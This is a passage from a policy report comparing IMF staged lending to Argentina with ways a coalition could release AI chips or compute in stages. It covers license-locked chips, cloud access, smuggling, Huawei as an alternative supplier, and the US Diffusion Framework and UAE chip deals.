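Then, before the midterm elections that October, Argentines rushed to buy dollars, and Argentina's central bank and treasury sold reserves to meet the demand. The US Treasury provided a $20 billion currency swap, which works like a credit line. Argentina used $2.5 billion of it and repaid that in December with money from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Net reserves still ended the year $10 billion below the required floor.

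The Board granted a waiver in May 2026, lowered the reserves target for June and released about $1 billion more. By then the Fund had paid out three quarters of the loan, 13 months into a four-year program.

The third review also followed a change of targets. *The IMF Third Review of Argentina Will Test a Fiscal Target* (Morales, 2026) reported that the goal for the 2026 primary surplus had fallen from 2.2 to 1.4 percent of output. In late September the government said it had beaten its reserves target but might still ask for a waiver (Perfil, *El Gobierno no descarta pedir un waiver*, 2026). A month later, *Cómo seguirá el acuerdo con el FMI* (Arbia, 2026) reported that Argentina had met its fiscal and reserves targets. IMF staff and the government reached an agreement in October, and the Board is due to consider the $900 million payment in mid-December (Nuevo Diario Web, *Más deuda*, 2026).

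The swap reduced the Fund's leverage whether or not the United States pressed the Board to be lenient, because for a while Argentina had a credit line from Washington 20 times the size of its next instalment. None of this proves that the United States did press the Board. It is the Fund's largest shareholder, with about a sixth of the votes, but it can't approve or block a loan review alone.

### Too much already lent

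Argentina owed the Fund $57.3 billion at the end of 2025. By April 2026 its debt made up 34.5 percent of the Fund's outstanding loans, according to MercoPress' *IMF approves second review of Argentina program, unlocking US$1 billion disbursement* (2026). A lender with that much owed by one borrower has to consider how refusing the next payment could affect repayment of its existing loans.

Suppose an Argentine default would cost the Fund half of what it is owed, or about $29 billion. Paying out $900 million would then be cheaper than refusing if it cut the risk of default by more than about 3 percentage points, even if the Fund expected never to get the $900 million back. For a country that owed $5 billion, the risk would have to fall by more than 36 points. Losing half is an extreme assumption, since governments that fall behind with the Fund usually pay in the end. If a default cost only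 a tenth of the debt, the threshold for Argentina would be about 16 points.

Net payments also now run from Argentina to the Fund. Fund staff expect to lend Argentina $1.7 billion in 2027 and to collect $7.8 billion from it in principal, interest and charges. The remaining instalments therefore mostly serve to offset part of what Argentina has to pay the Fund. If the Fund withheld them, Argentina could respond by withholding its own, much larger payments.

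A heavily exposed lender still has reason to care about its conditions. Argentina can't repay the Fund without more reserves, so the Fund has an unusually strong interest in the reserve target. But it has the same interest in getting Argentina through the next few months, and when the two conflict, it tends to put the next few months first.

The statistical studies covered here provide less evidence about the Fund's financial exposure than about alliances. Stone found no link between the size of a country's quota and the length of its suspension. But he studied African countries, most of which were too small to endanger the Fund's finances, so his result is weak evidence about a large debtor like Argentina.

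### Admitting that a program failed

When the Fund stops a program, people can ask why it approved the program. The question is most awkward for very large loans. To lend above its normal limits, the Fund must find that a country meets four criteria, including a "reasonably strong prospect of success" for its policies. Staff apply the criteria again at later reviews, so abandoning Argentina's program would probably mean reversing a judgment they had published a few months earlier.

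In May 2026 staff found that Argentina met all four. In the same report, they called its reserve coverage "very inadequate" and said that its ability to repay the Fund was subject to exceptional risks. These findings can be consistent, since a program may have a good chance of success and still be dangerous. The press release was more flattering than the report. It said that implementation "has remained strong", while staff described performance through the end of 2025 as "mixed".

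That is only weak evidence that the Fund is protecting its reputation. The Fund also has a practical reason to avoid alarming investors, because harsh wording in a press release could start another run on the peso.

The Fund's reputation can also be a reason to withhold payment, since its approval is a weaker signal to investors if it is easy to get. But when Fund staff listed the reputational risks of the Argentine program, they worried about seeming insensitive to jobs and social conditions and didn't mention the risk of seeming too lenient.

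### Who gets hurt when the money stops

The Fund is supposed to help countries in crisis, and withholding money can deepen the crisis. A government can exploit this, because the worse its position becomes, the more harm the Fund would do by refusing to pay.

Stone tested a strong version of the argument, that cutting off money leads to coups. Africa had 71 coup attempts in the period he studied, but he found no evidence that coups were less likely when a country's program was in good standing. Cabinet governments, elected or not, did survive longer when it was, by at least four months and probably by more than a year. This gives their leaders a personal reason to comply, and gives their foreign friends a reason to get payments restarted. But an ordinary change of government does a country much less damage than a coup.

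Coups and cabinet collapses are poor measures of harm to ordinary people, who could lose medicines or wages without any change of government. But they might not be better off if the program continued. The Boston University review links Fund programs with more poverty, inequality and newborn deaths. Countries in programs are usually already in crisis, so it is hard to tell whether the programs cause these harms, but the links are a reason to doubt that paying is always the kind choice.

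A lender can reduce the problem by writing protections for the most vulnerable people into the program. Argentina's program has a target for social spending, and in late 2025 the country's child allowance and food aid covered about 96 percent of a basic basket of goods. The protection is incomplete because the borrowing government pays for it and may run short of money if the loan stops.

### Elections

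A lender may not want to cut off a government just before a vote, because voters and opposition parties could accuse it of taking sides. Stone found that suspensions in Africa were slightly shorter when an election was approaching. But the effect was tiny, and he couldn't distinguish it from zero once he accounted for countries' ties to major powers.

In Argentina, the election seems to have affected the borrower's results more than it affected the lender's decision. The government missed the December target partly because voters feared a change of policy and bought dollars. The Board then waited until seven months after the vote to release the next payment.

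Argentina's fifth review, in 2027, will be a harder test. It depends on results at the end of June, and the instalment becomes available on 31 July, a few months before a presidential election. A compute provider could avoid scheduling reviews near elections, but it would then give up its influence just when a government has the strongest reason to overspend.

### The case for the Fund

The Fund does withhold money. An IMF study that Stone cites found that noncompliance interrupted 70 percent of 1990s programs at some point. Large borrowers aren't exempt. In December 2001 the Fund refused to complete a review for Argentina, which stopped paying its private creditors within weeks. The Fund stopped paying Argentina again in 2019. It also kept El Salvador waiting for 15 months.

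Old ties to France don't always help, either. Senegal belongs to the CFA franc zone, whose members had much shorter suspensions in the 1990s, but it has gone about two years without new Fund lending. Hidden debt is a more serious breach than a missed target, and Senegal's new leaders have distanced themselves from France, so this one case doesn't overturn Stone's result, though it suggests the 1990s pattern may not hold today.

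The Fund sometimes stops lending for reasons unrelated to compliance. Pakistan lost access to Fund money after it tested a nuclear weapon, and regained it when it agreed to help the United States against the Taliban in 2001. Its economic management was poor throughout. Borrowers who see this learn that the money depends on their foreign policy, so they have little reason to fix their budgets.

Leniency can also be the right response to bad luck. Argentina comfortably met its fiscal target for 2025, and no government can fully control a run on its currency before an election. After the vote, Argentina began buying dollars every day, and by May its net reserves had risen by $4.8 billion. The Board could reasonably call that corrective action, which is one of its grounds for a waiver.

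This defense covers only part of the shortfall. Argentina had already missed its reserves target in June, four months before the vote, and staff partly blamed the December miss on earlier delays in building reserves. When the Board granted the waiver, later purchases had made up less than half of the gap. Argentina also had US support, a huge debt to the Fund, a program that the Fund had publicly praised and a population at risk. We can't separate the effects of these from a fair allowance for bad luck, so we can't tell whether a small country with no powerful allies and little debt to the Fund would have received the same treatment.

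### What a provider can credibly withhold

A provider has leverage only to the extent that its own politics allow it to withhold benefits. A compute coalition would face much the same pressures as the Fund, and some members would consider their alliances when deciding who should get chips.

Stone proposed making the Fund more independent of its leading shareholders, as many governments have done with their central banks. States that make or control advanced chips may refuse to give an outside body that much power, but they could still use his finding about where politics enters. If a missed condition stops shipments automatically, a member's friends will concentrate on getting them restarted. So before anyone knows which member will be suspended, the coalition needs to agree on how long a suspension lasts and what the member must do to end it.

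The agreement would also have to cover what coalition members do on their own. If one of them can sell chips directly to a suspended country, it can do what the US Treasury's swap did for Argentina and make the suspension matter much less.

A coalition that gives compute away has no loan to lose, but its companies might own data centers in the member's territory or depend on the member's orders. Like creditors, they would lobby against a suspension because they could lose money. If the member's hospitals relied on coalition compute, cutting it off could also harm patients, which would make the threat hard to believe. The coalition could exempt such uses from the start and threaten to cut off only the compute it would be willing to withhold.

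The lender may do better to choose a milder penalty that the member is sure it will impose. In the example at the start of this section, a member certain of a three-stage suspension expects to lose 189.7, which is more than the 150 it would gain by breaking the rule. If it instead faces a four-stage suspension that it thinks has a 60 percent chance of happening, its expected loss is only 148, which is too small to deter it.

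## Which forms of compute can be withheld or withdrawn

A coalition willing to suspend a member also needs something it can stop supplying. The Fund can simply withhold the next loan instalment. A coalition can supply compute in several forms, and some are much easier to stop than others.

### How a chip differs from a loan

A government that borrows to pay for imports and old debts soon spends the money and has new bills to pay in the next half-year, but a chip delivered in the first stage still works in the fifth. Each delivery therefore makes the member less dependent on the next one. If the shipments are equal, a member suspended after its first shipment has half the chips it would have had after the second, while a member suspended after its seventh has seven eighths of the chips it would have had after the eighth.

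A borrower also still has to repay the lender after receiving the last installment. A chip buyer pays on delivery, so the seller has no money at risk but no further claim on the buyer. It would be difficult to repossess 10,000 chips from an unwilling country.

A coalition can partly get around this by supplying access to chips instead of the chips themselves, or by supplying chips that need its permission to run. Suppose the coalition suspends a member that has received 10,000 chips, or access to 10,000, in each of four stages and expects another 10,000. The table shows how many chips the member can use six months later.

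| Form of compute | If the coalition's control holds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold to the member | 40,000 | 40,000, plus any it smuggles in |
| Chips in the member's territory that a coalition company owns | 0 | Up to 40,000, if the government seizes them and gets them running |
| Cloud access from abroad | 0 | Whatever it can rent through front companies |
| Chips that need an operating license | 0, once its licenses run out | Up to 40,000, if its engineers defeat the lock |

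### Chips sold outright

A government can quickly stop future deliveries by refusing an export license, its permission to ship controlled goods to a named buyer. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, began requiring licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The rule took effect on 19 November, three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, according to a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Some shipments already on their way got 30 days' grace.

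The same rule shows how little a government can do about chips that have already been exported. It covers data centers anywhere in the world that use US-controlled chips to provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, among other countries. The rule is meant to stop these companies from getting around the export ban by renting chips abroad (BIS 2026). The United States can't switch off exported chips, so it gives data centers that already serve these companies 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

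A member that loses its deliveries can try to buy chips through someone else. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, notes that a smuggler can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and later shipped them to China.

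The member could also retaliate by selling its older chips to a buyer that the coalition wants to keep out. The member would lose some compute, but a coalition that had already cancelled shipments to it would have few threats left. The coalition could refuse repairs and software support, but this would probably take years to wear down the member's stock.

### Chips that a coalition company keeps

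If a coalition company builds a data center in the member's territory and keeps ownership of the chips, it can lock out local users within hours. Removing the hardware is harder, because the servers have to get past the member's police and customs. The government could also seize the site, cut its power or detain its staff.

A government that seized a data center would need engineers, spare parts and a way to reinstall the software without the company's passwords. But ordinary chips don't need anyone's permission to start, so a capable state could probably get many of them running. The risk of scaring off other foreign investors may be a stronger deterrent.

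US policy already depends partly on who owns the chips. The November rule exempts qualifying buyers with US headquarters from the new license requirements in the five countries, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. Favoring these buyers is a reasonable precaution against smuggling, since a large American company has a lot to lose if its chips turn up in China, but it does not protect the chips from seizure.

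Ownership also doesn't determine who uses the chips. A Malaysian data center can belong to an American company and still have Chinese tenants, so the rule on remote access applies too. It starts at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip power, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when it came out in 2022. The rule adds together data centers that operate as a single network, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a tenant's work between two linked sites.

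### Cloud access from abroad

With cloud access, the chips sit in a coalition country and the member's researchers and companies use them over the internet. The provider can close their accounts immediately, and the member has no hardware to seize.

Closing the member's accounts stops its next project, but the member keeps whatever it has already downloaded, including any AI models it has trained. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for months, but running one copy takes far fewer, so the member may still be able to run its models elsewhere.

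Cloud access is also the easiest form to reduce a little at a time. A coalition could cut a member's allowance by a tenth for a late report and restore it the day the report arrives. Schelling thought a recipient would believe a threat of this sort of small penalty. Providers already record the type of chip and the hours each customer uses for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, rates these records as usable today. Software can tell AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy when users cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it on users who disguise their work. A customer can also spread its work over several providers so that none of them sees all of it.

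The main drawback of offering members rented compute abroad is that they know how easily it could be withdrawn. Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reports that Malaysia is planning a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) AI project meant to give it more control over its national data. A government with that aim won't value rented time on chips in another country as highly as chips of its own.

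Even so, cloud access gives a coalition more leverage over a member that accepts it. Suppose the member in the table values a rented chip half as much as one it owns. If suspended, it would lose the use of all 50,000 rented chips it would have had, which are worth as much to it as 25,000 of its own. If the chips were sold outright, it would lose only the next 10,000. The harder problem is getting members to join on those terms.

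### Chips that stop without a license

An operating license is meant to let the coalition withdraw compute even when the chips are in the member's own buildings. The chips stop working or slow down unless the coalition regularly renews a digital key. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed building a security module into every advanced data center chip. This protected component would block the chip if its license had expired or its built-in software was out of date.

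*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives the most detailed of the simple designs. The design changes the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts the hardware. Each license is a small file containing the identity of one chip, a serial number and a usage allowance, measured in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. A regulator signs the file with a private key, a secret number that only it has. The firmware holds the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't forge one.

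The chip then follows these steps:

1. When it starts, it confirms that the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature.
2. It looks for a license that matches its own identity, has a valid signature and has a higher serial number than any license it has used before.
3. It permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another license.

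Petrie calls this "offline licensing" because the chip never has to connect to the internet. The owner can request each license file by email and load it by hand. The regulator can only decline to send the next license. It has no command to turn the chip off, and it doesn't see what the chip is computing.

Petrie's sample license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for such chips. Short licenses let the regulator cut a chip off sooner, but the chip needs tamper-resistant memory to record each one, and Petrie thought it might have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If each license uses up one bit and the chip has 60, weekly licenses would run out in 14 months and monthly ones in five years. Longer licenses use up the memory more slowly, but in this design the owner loses the unused part of a license whenever the chip powers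 down.

The firmware change would be enough by itself on any chip that checks the manufacturer's signature on firmware, refuses older versions, and has some memory that outsiders can't rewrite. These features are common, and Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three. Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six.

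Several obvious ways to cheat have fairly simple defenses. The serial numbers stop an owner from using a license twice, and the chip's identity stops the owner from sharing one license among thousands of chips. An owner could also save up licenses before breaking the rules, so the regulator should ask for proof that the chip has used its old licenses before issuing more. Otherwise, a coalition member holding six months of unused licenses would have six months to find a way around the lock.

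Physical attacks are harder to prevent. Someone with the right equipment might tamper with the wiring that feeds the meter or disable the part that halts the chip. Petrie thought such attacks would be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That may be enough to stop a smuggler, but it might not stop a government with its own laboratories. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, favors these features but still thinks it would be unsafe to send the chips to China or Russia (Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*).

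As an intermediate step, CNAS suggested making chips that permanently show signs of tampering and inspecting them from time to time. Ansari recommends a similar standard, modeled on nuclear inspections. This would work well on a member that still wants the next shipment, because inspectors would catch tampering and the coalition could withhold the shipment, but it would do little about a member that has decided to leave and no longer cares what the inspectors find.

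### How far the technology and the law have come

Petrie thought regulators could have the firmware version in use within a year. More than two years later, operating licenses for AI chips are still mostly a research proposal. Ansari's April 2026 survey lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still lack a working prototype. This metering would count the calculations a chip performs, which is more demanding than counting clock cycles. The survey cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop a full system, and another four years to get it into enough of the world's chips. If they started now, they would finish in 2032 at the earliest and possibly as late as the end of 2034.

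Researchers disagree about where to put the lock. One design spreads 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. At up to 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. Another design puts a separate guard processor in a sealed case around the chip, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. The cheapest option uses counters already in Nvidia's chips. Ansari considers it the weakest, because engineers designed the counters to find faults and owners can get at them through the firmware.

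Methods for checking a chip's location are further along than methods for switching it off. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for such checks, points to working prototypes on H100 chips. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could reveal which country the chips are in. An owner can defeat a location check by taking the chip offline, but Burga argues that the missing reply would itself alert the authorities.

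US lawmakers have also favored tracking chips over disabling them. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist, first planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Chip Security Act that he and seven others introduced in May 2025 required chipmakers to verify their chips' location (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025)). *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the draft avoided mandatory kill switches and put off any measures to slow chips until after a feasibility study.

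The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 is looser still. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require some form of security on exported chips. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" on-site audits would meet this requirement. An owner that knows when an audit is scheduled can return any diverted chips before the auditors arrive.

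The act is one of three export control measures that lawmakers moved into the annual defense bill in July, over Beijing's objections (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Negotiators had been expected to finish the text in December. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Foster says the company's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*). Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

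If Congress passes the act this month, a coalition would get better evidence about where chips are but no new way to stop them. It could still use that evidence at a review, when it decides whether to send more chips.

### Why a buyer might refuse a locked chip

Some objections are about security. The US National Security Agency once promoted the Clipper chip as a way to make communications safer, but the chip contained a back door that let officials read private data. CNAS argues that a well-designed lock needs no back door, and Petrie's version doesn't have one, but it does rely on new keys that could be stolen. Someone who stole the regulator's key could issue unlimited licenses, while the manufacturer's key could be used to do more damage, because altered firmware might stop chips as well as unlock them.

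A buyer may worry more about the regulator than about a thief. The regulator could refuse renewals for reasons unrelated to the agreement, much as Pakistan lost access to Fund money over a nuclear test. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, perhaps two thirds of them, to sign each license. That protects against one stolen key but makes it fairly easy to shut a member down. If six of nine states must sign, any four can stop a member's chips by not signing. A threshold of three would let a rule-breaker with three allies keep its chips running indefinitely. A coalition would have to decide which risk worries it more, and a prospective member would want to know the threshold before buying.

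A buyer that distrusts the lock can look for chips without one. CNAS thought this was manageable because the supply chain for the most advanced chips runs through a few allied countries, which could agree to put locks in all of those chips. Ansari warns that the supply chain may not stay this concentrated for much longer than it takes to develop the locks.

Burga's proposal would let companies in less trusted countries import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year if the chips have special security features, or 200 if they don't. A coalition could similarly offer a member more chips, or earlier ones, in return for accepting the lock.

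### Aging chips and better algorithms

Chips that a member already owns keep their speed but become outdated as better ones are released. According to the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia claims that its new Rubin design does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as its predecessor, Blackwell, and plans another generation for 2028. If Nvidia is right, a member with a limited power supply could do more than five times as much work by replacing its Blackwell chips with Rubins. A member that wants to keep up with other countries will therefore continue to want deliveries, which is the coalition's best answer to the last-instalment problem.

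Better algorithms weaken the leverage that comes from withholding new chips, because they let old chips do more. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. Some of that drop probably comes from newer hardware, which a suspended member wouldn't get, but much of the progress is in software. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do.

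Suppose a certain model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better algorithms alone cut that number to a quarter each year. A member with 40,000 chips can't train the model now, but it could in about eight months, even if the coalition stopped all deliveries in the meantime. After two years, it would need only about 6,000 chips. In practice it might take longer, because the member has to learn the new methods and leading companies keep some of theirs secret.

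Which effect matters more depends on what the member wants. If its companies compete with foreign ones, better algorithms help everyone, and a member with old chips still falls behind. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But if the member wants to reach a fixed level of capability, such as a system that can help design a weapon, its old chips will eventually be enough as algorithms improve. Withholding deliveries is therefore weakest against some of the uses a coalition would most want to prevent. In 2024, CNAS noted the same problem with export controls, which have to cover more and more hardware to keep a given capability out of reach. In terms of the earlier test, the gain from breaking the deal (*G*) can grow even if the coalition ships nothing.

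### Chinese chips as an alternative

A suspended member could also turn to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *China's AI Chip Deficit* put the figure at about 5 percent in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even after assuming that Huawei makes far more chips than public estimates suggest. Huawei's main obstacle for now is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

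Most of the AI chips Huawei makes also stay in China. The company expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, up from $7.5 billion, because of orders from Chinese firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026)). It can't meet demand in China and recently raised the price of one of its chips by 60 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

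Reliable totals for exports are hard to find, probably because there have been few large sales. Huawei has been exploring deployments in Malaysia and Egypt, and is considering Latin America (Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). The most advanced case is Malaysia's data project, for which the government was leaning toward Huawei in September despite strong US opposition. Choosing Huawei would make Malaysia the first foreign government known to have picked Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. But Malaysia had not announced a supplier, and the number of chips was unclear (Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*). Even if Huawei received the whole budget in a single year,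 that would be only about 4 percent of its expected AI chip revenue for 2026.

A coalition's position is less safe than these figures suggest, because Huawei wouldn't have to match Nvidia's output to replace one small country's supply. The member in the table expects 20,000 chips a year. If it needed four Huawei chips to replace each of those, it would need 80,000 a year, half the number that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install in a single data center in Inner Mongolia. Beijing backs the export of Chinese AI technology and might well find that many for a government that had just fallen out with a US-led coalition.

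Even a poor replacement can be enough to make a member leave. In the earlier example, eight equal instalments leave the member 70 per stage after costs, against a threshold of 52.6. If the member could leave the coalition and get Chinese chips worth just 18 per stage, the schedule would no longer give it enough reason to stay. The coalition would have to offer more per stage or choose a form of compute that it can withdraw entirely.

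Withholding chips, or threatening to, can also strengthen rival suppliers. Shares in China's chip suppliers rose in late November as investors bet that tighter US controls would push Chinese AI developers toward domestic chips (Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026)). For now, extra orders can't add much to Huawei's output, because memory is scarce and more money won't quickly fix that. If Chinese memory makers catch up, any member the coalition suspends could become a lasting customer of Chinese chipmakers.

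## What US chip deals show about staged release

No coalition has yet released compute in stages, but the United States has come close to doing so alone. In January 2025 it published a schedule that would have let approved foreign companies buy more chips each quarter. It dropped the schedule four months later and has since decided country by country who gets chips and on what terms.

### A schedule that never ran

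The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion was one of the Biden administration's last rules. The administration wanted to keep advanced chips away from China while making sure other countries' AI ran "on American rails", as the White House put it in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The Framework sorted countries into three groups. Companies in the United States and 18 close partners could buy chips with few restrictions, while buyers in China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect a refusal. The middle group had about 150 countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

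Under the rule's text, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS would normally approve licenses for each country in the middle group until they totaled 790 million units of processing performance for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. After that it would refuse. A government could get up to twice as much by giving the United States formal assurances, though the rule didn't specify what it had to promise. A buyer could also import about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, and these didn't count toward the country's limit.

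The country limit set a three-year total without spreading it over the period. A country whose companies ordered quickly could use up its allowance in the first year, and the United States would then have had nothing more to offer it until 2028. The Framework staged access through a separate set of ceilings for approved companies, which rose over time.

| Quarter | Most chips an approved company could have in one country (H100s, approximate) |
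|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 40,000 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 60,000 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 80,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 120,000 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 170,000 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 220,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 320,000 |

These chips didn't count toward the country's limit either, so one approved company could end up with more than six times its country's basic allowance. The schedule was also back-loaded, so at the end of the first year a company could have less than a third of what it would be allowed in 2027.

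The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) didn't set any limits beyond 2027 because security needs and the industry were changing too fast, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). As a useful side effect, companies couldn't tell which increase would be the last. Gradual exchange tends to break down when both sides know that.

### What an approved company had to do

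A company from the middle group could get approval only if its government had an arrangement with the United States. The company had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain and disclose significant Chinese stakes in its business. An outside assessor had to certify the security of its data centers every year. The company also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips and a way to show that they hadn't left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

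An approved company had to send BIS an inventory of its chips and a list of its customers every six months, keep records for five years and allow on-site reviews. BIS could revoke the approval of any company that didn't comply.

These conditions are fairly complete, but they differ greatly from the IMF's in how each stage is released. The Fund pays nothing until its Board completes a review. Under the Framework, the ceiling went up on the first day of each quarter unless BIS stepped in, so the company could buy more chips even if BIS fell behind on its inspections. Such delays were a real possibility, since CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* describes the agency as understaffed and underfunded. The Fund's approach is safer for a provider with few inspectors, although the recipient has to wait whenever the provider is late.

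The Framework set a simpler rule for companies based in the United States or a close partner. Once approved, they could put at most 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one country outside the trusted group, and at most 25 percent in all such countries together. A company with a million chips could place up to 70,000 in the UAE, and it had to own 100,000 more overall to place another 7,000 there. This kept most of each company's compute in trusted countries without anyone having to judge the UAE's behavior.

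### What happened to the Framework

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Framework and told officials not to enforce it. The administration still hadn't formally repealed the Framework by July 2026, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The first half-yearly company reports would have been due in July 2025, so there is no evidence on whether the schedule would have worked.

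BIS offered a "three-year roadmap" that lasted four months, which is some evidence of how long a provider's promises last. A company that had started replacing its Chinese equipment to qualify would have lost the reward it was working toward.

A recipient has to trust the provider to deliver if it complies, as well as to withhold if it doesn't. In the earlier example of eight equal instalments of 100, the member breaks the deal now if it thinks there is more than about a 17 percent chance that the provider will cancel the next instalment regardless of what the member does. The chance could easily be higher than that if the provider's policy may change at the next election.

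### The UAE's route to license-free chips

The UAE had accepted conditions before the Framework existed. In 2024 the Biden administration supported a partnership between Microsoft and G42, the UAE's leading AI company, as CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* recounts. According to CEPA, one condition was that G42 cut ties with Chinese technology firms.

In May 2025, days after the US dropped the Framework, President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments agreed on a new framework for AI cooperation. It reportedly allowed the UAE 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The White House said the UAE had committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion", according to The Cipher Brief. The UAE also promised to match its own AI projects with investment in American ones. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* pointed out that much else about that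 month's Gulf deals remained secret or perhaps undecided.

At the reported rate of 500,000 chips a year, 1.5 million would arrive over three years, far more than the 50,000 to 100,000 H100s allowed under the old country cap. This comparison overstates the increase, because American cloud companies were to receive most of the chips and would have had their own allowances under the Framework.

The first licenses reportedly came in October 2025, after the UAE had set out plans for matching investments. They did not include G42. In November, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GB300s. On the rough assumption that one GB300 is equivalent to three H100s, that is about 105,000 H100s. The abandoned Framework would have allowed an approved company 100,000 by then.

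The first deliveries were reported in May 2026, a year after the agreement. On 10 July the United States dropped the license requirement for the UAE government, G42, its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), sets no limit on quantity.

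BIS moved the UAE into a group of trusted countries, which would normally have ended the license requirement for every buyer there. To keep the requirement for companies that weren't on the approved list, BIS used a worldwide license requirement from the Framework, which it had otherwise stopped enforcing.

### Did anyone check the conditions?

In a staged arrangement, the provider releases each part because the recipient kept its commitments on the last one. The UAE made promises and then received access in steps, first a limited number of licenses, then a larger approval for its own company, and finally open access. But it's hard to find a link between these steps and whether the UAE had kept its commitments.

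Each stage came with a different condition. The October condition concerned investment, and the November one concerned security and reporting. Commerce said in November that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still open when it announced the approval. In July, the new condition required G42 and Core42 to become American companies to keep their status. None of the official announcements reported how well the UAE had met the previous condition.

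BIS also had little to review when it lifted the license requirement. If the first chips arrived in May, only about two months had passed, and under the old Framework a company would not yet have filed its first regular report on them.

Commerce offered some evidence about the UAE as a whole, calling it a regional leader in controlling strategic trade and noting that BIS keeps an export control officer there who works with local authorities. But it didn't disclose how many chips had arrived, where they were, or whether G42 had met the November requirements. Officials may have checked all of this privately, and G42 may have passed easily, but the public can't tell. In Sri Lanka's case, anyone can read which targets the country missed and why the Fund paid anyway.

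### What the United States can still withhold

Under the July rule, BIS expects to receive about 50 fewer license applications a year across all kinds of goods, a reduction it values at 25 hours of work and $950. Each of those applications would have given BIS a chance to ask questions or refuse a license before a shipment left.

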